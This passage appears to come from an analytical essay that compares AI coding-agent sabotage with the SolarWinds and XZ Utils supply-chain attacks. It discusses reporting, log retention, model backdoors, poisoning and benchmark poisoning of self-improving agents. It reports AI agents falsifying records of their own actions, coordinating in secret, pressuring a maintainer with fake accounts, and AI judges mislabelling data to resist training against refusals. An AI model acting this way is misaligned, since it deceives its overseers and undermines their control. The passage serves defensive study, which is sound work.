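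A rule requiring laboratories to report only confirmed sabotage would leave suspected cases unreported, the same gap that kept Volexity from warning SolarWinds in 2020. A laboratory may need months to decide whether an agent made a mistake, exploited a badly designed task or meant to cause harm. Anthropic took about six weeks to revise its explanation of the break-ins. Laboratories would learn more from one another if they also reported serious behaviour they could not yet explain.

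Outside evaluators can ask questions that staff have not thought of, if they can see enough and publish what they find. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. Akinai Kanehiro (2026) reports for a Japanese news site that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Under the terms of the November review, Anthropic could remove private information, but METR could disclose any removals and whether they mattered to the findings.

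Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that access for auditors is not enough. She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, so auditors have few clear claims to check. She thinks companies need to open the evidence itself to outsiders, because safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on the private judgement of a few people. Some details of monitoring have to stay private, since a future model might learn from them how to avoid detection. But a company can publish how many incidents it found, how long each took to discover and what led to the discovery without revealing those details.

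None of these outsiders can investigate an old incident if the laboratory has deleted the records. If Anthropic had kept transcripts for only 90 days, those of the January break-in would have been gone by August. Gaps in some US agencies' records caused the same problem after SolarWinds. The records also have to be stored where agents cannot change them, because the agents in the Hugging Face breach had experimented with false entries in the records of their own actions.

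A 90-day retention period for transcripts would be far too short for a backdoor, because the code may stay in use for years. A laboratory could link each change in its codebase to the transcript of the agent that wrote it, and keep the transcript for at least as long as the code is in use. An engineer who found a suspicious function two years later could then see what the agent had been asked to do, what it wrote while doing it, and what other code it changed that day.

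## Does the comparison hold?

A sabotaging agent might resemble the SolarWinds intruders in ways other than discovery. The table compares six features of the SolarWinds campaign with those of a misaligned coding agent that sabotages a laboratory's code without anyone directing it.

| Feature | SolarWinds | Coding agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Intruders broke into the company's network | The laboratory gives the agent access | Fails |
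| Place of tampering | The build server, after code review | Usually the source code, before review | Carries over in part |
| Waiting | The backdoor lay dormant, then waited for an operator | Harmful code can stay in use long after the agent has finished | Carries over |
| Selection of targets | Operators chose about 100 organisations out of thousands | Certain circumstances may set off harmful behaviour without anyone choosing them | Carries over in part |
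| Contact with an operator | Operators sent commands to the copies they had chosen | Nobody is directing the agent | Fails |
| Discovery | Customers had about eight months to notice the active backdoor | The laboratory has detailed records but may not search them | Carries over in part |

An AI agent does not need to break in as the SolarWinds attackers did, so a laboratory loses the chance to detect a break-in. But the laboratory knows which agents it is running and can limit and record what they do, which SolarWinds could not do with intruders it did not know about.

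The place of tampering matches fully only if the laboratory lets the agent change the build system as well as the source code.

### No intelligence service behind the agent

The comparison is weakest on purpose and organisation. The SVR had a settled aim and staff who could work on one operation for years. It also got feedback, first from the harmless test run, which showed that SolarWinds would ship inserted code, and then from SUNBURST, which reported which networks it had reached.

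Nobody has shown a lasting aim of this kind in a deployed model. In April, Anthropic found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals in Mythos Preview, but it had only "moderate confidence" that the model would not attempt any of the risk pathways. One reason is that no assessment can cover every situation in which people will use a model.

A model would also struggle to learn whether its sabotage was working. Anthropic knew its monitors had weaknesses but thought Mythos Preview was unlikely to exploit them, because the model did not know about them and had no feedback to help it improve an attack. Ordinary coding work provides more feedback than this suggests, since an author sees which changes reviewers accept and what they object to. But an agent that has finished its task will not normally find out what happened to its code.

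Many copies of a model could perhaps do the work of the SVR's staff, but they would have to coordinate. Anthropic argued that a complex plan would have to pass between copies as text, through channels that monitors or employees watch. If it reached hundreds of copies over a few days, somebody would probably notice. The Hugging Face breach, in which hundreds of agents coordinated through an improvised message board, weakens this argument somewhat. But those agents were in a test with many of the usual protections removed, and Anthropic's argument was about use with safeguards in place.

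These differences are good reasons not to expect a patient, well-run campaign from today's models. They matter less for a single harmful change, because an agent that held a harmful aim only briefly could still leave a backdoor that stays in the code afterward.

### Waiting across model generations

A backdoor written by a coding agent could lie dormant for much longer than SUNBURST's two weeks. In the risk pathway closest to SolarWinds, a later model uses the backdoor, so the wait could span several model generations.

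The backdoor can remain in place without having any goals, but someone or something still has to use it. An SVR officer who took over the operation could learn the backdoor's location from the notes, while a later model would have to find it and might have no goal that using it would serve.

A misaligned model could try to solve this problem by interfering with the next model's training to pass on its aims. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on protecting AI models from tampering, suggests that a sufficiently capable model might do this. According to the report, current models probably lacked the necessary intelligence, independence and awareness of their situation, but might gain them in the near future. The model would also have to sabotage both the code and the training, and each act would give the laboratory a chance to discover the plan.

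### Does the model choose its targets?

The intruders sent the same backdoor to every customer and activated only the copies they wanted. Context-dependent misalignment can look similar from outside, since a model may behave well in almost all contexts and badly in a few, but the model may not have chosen those few.

Suppose training has left a model with a tendency to falsify results whenever a task mentions cruelty to animals. It would falsify them in a school project as readily as in an important safety test. The damage would occur wherever the subject came up, and most of it would probably be trivial.

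The resemblance to target selection is real if something in the model does the selecting, for example by recognising that certain code belongs to a monitor and that few people will read the change. In a commentary on Anthropic's August report, thezvi doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than the pervasive kind, because the "context" could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it or that it has a lot to gain.

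There is some evidence that models can choose in this way. In the study by Lynch and colleagues, AI judges gave far more false labels when true ones would have helped train future models to stop refusing requests on ethical grounds. But the researchers had told the judges about this consequence, and it is harder for a model to work out alone which piece of a laboratory's code matters most.

An investigator with several cases could look at where the harmful changes occurred. If they were concentrated in important, poorly watched code more than the agent's normal workload would explain, something was probably selecting targets. One or two cases would be too few to tell.

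### XZ Utils: the trusted contributor

The 2024 attack on XZ Utils may be a better match than SolarWinds for an AI agent that already has permission to write code. XZ Utils is a small set of free compression tools found on nearly every Linux system. A contributor known as Jia Tan added a backdoor that would have let the attacker run commands on affected machines without logging in.

Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces the preparations back to October 2021, when Jia Tan sent the project a harmless change, followed by one that fixed an apparent problem with reproducible builds. Lasse Collin, who maintained the project as an unpaid hobby, was short of time and in poor mental health. During 2022 several people complained by email about his slow progress and urged him to hand over control. Cox thinks they were probably fake identities created to get Jia Tan more authority.

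By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could add code to the project directly, and in March 2023 first published a release. The backdoor followed in February 2024, about two years and four months after the first contribution. According to *Half a Second* (Mastronardi, 2026), a book about the case, nobody has identified the person or group behind the name.

Andres Freund, a software developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor because it slowed down remote logins to his computer. A failed login that had taken 0.3 seconds now took 0.8. Freund explained in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) that logins were also using too much processing power and a testing tool was reporting errors. Freund, who stressed that he was not a security researcher, first suspected that someone had tampered with one Linux distribution's copy of XZ Utils. He then traced the problem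 to XZ Utils itself and announced it on 29 March 2024, 34 days after the first infected release.

By then, the affected versions had reached mostly pre-release editions of Linux. Cox estimates in *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security* that within a few more months they would have been running in sensitive places worldwide.

Red Hat's systems had begun to report errors on 4 March, before Freund noticed a symptom, and Jia Tan responded with a supposed fix that Cox calls a misdirection. As with Orion's odd traffic in 2020, an ordinary explanation was available. The attackers were unlucky, or less careful than the makers of SUNSPOT, because their backdoor had noticeable side effects.

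### Why XZ Utils may fit better

The XZ project knowingly gave Jia Tan permission to change its code, as a laboratory does with a coding agent, whereas SolarWinds gave its intruders no permission. The infected releases in both cases carried genuine signatures, but only the XZ signature belonged to the author of the harmful code. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) classes XZ as an insider attack and notes that it shows the limits of checking signatures when people install software.

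Earned trust can also make reviewers less careful. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) uses XZ as a precedent for a fictional story set in an AI laboratory, where an engineer has worked for months with an AI coding assistant called Sphinx. When he worries that loading a certain kind of file could be dangerous, Sphinx agrees that he is right in general but tells him this file is safe because the company's own build system produced it. SolarWinds' customers trusted its updates for much the same reason.

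The paper also describes an attack in which one of Anthropic's Mythos models used fake accounts and deceptive emails to pressure the maintainer of a software project. A bystander flagged the proposed change as suspicious, and the maintainer rejected it. Human judgement stopped the attack, which is not entirely reassuring because persuasion works by influencing judgement.

XZ is an imperfect match too. Jia Tan spent years earning access, whereas a laboratory may give a new model access on its first day, partly because earlier models did good work. Whoever was behind the name apparently had a long-term plan, which nobody has shown in a deployed model. XZ also had only one main maintainer, Collin, and participants at an industry meeting described in *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025) attributed the attack partly to this. A large laboratory has many more reviewers, though they also have far more code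 to read.

Most of the XZ backdoor was in the project's repository, among files that reviewers had little reason to read, but the lines that activated it appeared only in the packages Jia Tan published. Comparing those packages with the repository could have exposed the extra lines. An agent that submitted its whole backdoor as ordinary source code would leave no such mismatch.

*Federated Trust* suggests requiring signatures from two of three independent parties for each release. To publish the backdoor, Jia Tan would then have had to steal a second key or persuade someone else to approve the release. The equivalent for a laboratory is approval by independent reviewers, which offers less protection if the author and all the reviewers are copies of one model.

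### When a person has corrupted the model

In the cases discussed so far, the harmful aim is the model's own. A person could also corrupt the model by tampering with its training data or swapping its weights for an altered set. The model might then write the same harmful code, but the laboratory would be facing a human opponent.

Banerjee and Aarne describe several things such an attacker might put into a model. One is a systematic political bias, which testers can find fairly easily because it appears in so many answers. Another is a basic backdoor, which makes the model misbehave when it meets a particular trigger. The most serious is a secret loyalty, which makes the model work towards the attacker's goals in many situations without a trigger.

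Basic backdoors are already feasible. Banerjee and Aarne cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models with up to 13 billion parameters, though the most capable models are probably much larger. A backdoor may even have arisen by accident. In a shorter essay, Banerjee reports that the training data for Grok 4, a model from xAI, contained so many posts by someone well known for bypassing AI safeguards that mentioning him in a prompt could turn off the model's safeguards.

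Banerjee is unsure how dangerous basic backdoors are. A backdoor that affected every American codebase would do a lot of harm, but testers might well notice it before release. If it responded only to an obscure phrase, it would be easier to hide but would affect far less code. The SolarWinds intruders largely avoided this trade-off because they could spread a quiet backdoor widely and then activate only the few copies they wanted.

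Secret loyalties would also avoid the trade-off, because the model itself could judge when to act. Banerjee and Aarne thought models could not yet scheme on someone's behalf in this way. Banerjee adds in an essay that the danger depends on two uncertain assumptions: that training can reliably give a model a particular disposition, and that others would struggle to prove it was there. If both hold, a loyal model might also pass its loyalty on to its successors.

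The comparison with SolarWinds is much closer if someone has corrupted the model. That person could have a settled aim, employ staff and choose the targets. If the model could send and receive messages, it could also have an operator.

Opinions differ on how likely this is. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers and rate company insiders, including senior executives, who can often override security controls, as moderately likely. Anthropic's August report rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low. According to *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the company argued that such an attack would be hard to carry out undetected and that few people would have a motive to cause a catastrophe, but the post describes this argument as unsatisfying.

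The argument about motive is sound for catastrophes but weaker for espionage. A state that wanted only to read a laboratory's secrets might corrupt a coding agent without wanting a catastrophe, and the backdoor it left could still help someone else cause one. The SolarWinds campaign also shows that at least one intelligence service will spend more than a year preparing to tamper with a supplier's software.

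### When an outsider misleads a sound agent

An attacker may not need to tamper with the model. In *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes a news report on an experiment in which an Israeli start-up examined the instructions that companies publish on their websites for AI systems. On 120 sites, the instructions pointed to software packages or web addresses that nobody had registered.

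The researchers registered a few of the unclaimed names and published packages that only reported back to them. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company had run one. A few dozen more reports followed. According to the records, coding agents, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex, had been involved in the installations. The agents had no harmful aim and were following what looked like a supplier's own documentation. Schneier expects criminals to exploit this and compares the danger to SolarWinds.

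Investigators here would have needed a record of what the agent read before it installed the package. Access to the model's weights or training data would not have helped, because nothing was wrong with the model.

### Poisoned tests and self-modifying agents

An outsider can also mislead an agent in a way that lasts. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) studied self-improving coding agents, which take a benchmark (a set of test tasks) and then rewrite their own tools or instructions to score better. The underlying model does not change. The researchers asked whether someone who controlled only the benchmark could make later versions of the agent write insecure code in unrelated work.

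Researchers tested benchmark poisoning on three research systems: the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and Hyperagents. In the main experiment, the insecure code failed to check whether a website was genuine. After evolving on the poisoned benchmark, each agent solved ten new tasks three times, none of which called for insecure code. The table combines repeated runs.

| System | Model | New solutions with the flaw |
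|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered by the researchers | Qwen3.5-397B | 60 of 60 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered by the researchers | gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 60 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered by the researchers | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 60 |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 60 of 60 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60 of 60 |

Agents that evolved on a clean version of the benchmark did not write the flaw in any of 240 solutions, so the poisoned tasks almost certainly caused it.

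The attack sometimes failed. The unaltered Darwin Gödel Machine resisted it in early trials, apparently because its instructions discourage improvements that suit only one benchmark. Roesner and Kohno had to change those instructions to study the attack, which a real attacker in their scenario could not have done. Even with the new instructions, gpt-oss-120b built an insecure tool in one of two runs but never used it, and Sonnet 4.5 avoided making insecure code its default. The attack did succeed against Sonnet 4.5 on the other two systems, so using a stronger model is not a dependable defence.

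The researchers also tried to make agents write a deliberate backdoor, the kind of flaw closest to SUNBURST. This mostly failed because the agents tended to treat it as a quirk of the test tasks. Two other flaws, both careless code, spread more successfully. One was skipping a digital signature check, which agents did in new work at rates ranging from 15 of 48 solutions on SICA to 43 of 48 on the altered Darwin Gödel Machine.

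The main flaw was hard to remove once an agent had learned it. After further rounds on a clean benchmark, the three systems still produced it in 88 of 90 solutions. With a general security benchmark, to which the researchers had added a relevant task, the figure was 87 of 90. A benchmark designed with knowledge of the original flaw reduced it to 8 of 90, but only Hyperagents deleted the harmful instruction entirely. Thompson had programmed his compiler to reinsert its backdoor, whereas these agents kept the flaw because the later tests created too little pressure to remove it.

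Review by AI models was a weak defence. SICA's committee of three AI reviewers let the harmful instructions through. In one run the agent called the practice a "security anti-pattern" and proposed a correction, but the correction never took effect. When Roesner and Kohno added a reviewer devoted to security, it approved the first harmful change on the grounds that the agent would otherwise fail the test. It rejected the next one, after which the agent's new solutions were safe.

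The study is evidence that a sound agent can become a lasting source of insecure code without anyone altering its model. A laboratory might then mistake an outsider's sabotage for the model's own misalignment. The study does not show that anyone has done this to a commercial laboratory. Its benchmarks contained only tasks meant to teach the flaw, and Roesner and Kohno do not know whether a few poisoned tasks among many ordinary ones would work. Standard security tools would also have easily spotted such blatant flaws.

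### Is carelessness the bigger danger?

Most of the harm agents have caused so far came from recklessness or from trying to finish a task, so preparing for a hidden saboteur may distract labs from a more common danger. In a commentary, thezvi makes this objection to Anthropic's August report, which leaves sloppy code and honest mistakes out of its account of misalignment risk. According to the commentary, the failures at OpenAI that led to the Hugging Face breach mostly did incidental harm, including to a training pipeline, where such harm can be as bad as deliberate tampering.

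The commentary also includes a point from Nate Soares, who writes about AI risk. An AI that is careless when launching other agents or training a new model can produce a misaligned system without being misaligned itself.

The objection is right that careless flaws are more common than deliberate ones, at least in the known cases. But the expected harm also depends on how much damage each flaw does, and a saboteur can put a flaw where it does the most damage. Suppose a laboratory expects 100 careless security flaws for every deliberate one, and the deliberate one does 200 times as much damage as a typical careless one. The deliberate flaw would then account for two-thirds of the expected harm. Both figures are invented and nobody knows the real ones, so the objection isn't enough to determine how much a laboratory should spend on each danger.

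The choice is also less stark than it seems, because some checks work against both mistakes and malice. Anthropic says that its automatic tests of security rules make "mistakes and malice easier to notice", and limits on access and network traffic also work whatever the author intended. This helps because participants at the S3C2 meeting found that they could infer the intent of a code change only from its results.

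The overlap has limits. Cox calls accidental vulnerabilities and deliberate attacks "distinct problems with distinct potential solutions". An attacker can study the tests and design a flaw to pass them, so a check that catches most accidental flaws may catch far fewer deliberate ones. Freund found the XZ backdoor partly because the attackers had made mistakes.

Sabotage also requires a different response from an honest mistake. An engineer can usually fix a mistake by correcting the faulty lines, but if the flaw was deliberate, everything else from the same author is suspect. SolarWinds looked for ordinary weaknesses after the Justice Department's report in 2020 and missed the backdoor. The Linux distribution Debian was more cautious after Freund's warning. It replaced the infected version of XZ, then stopped its builds and rebuilt the build machines, apparently in case the backdoor had spread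 to them.
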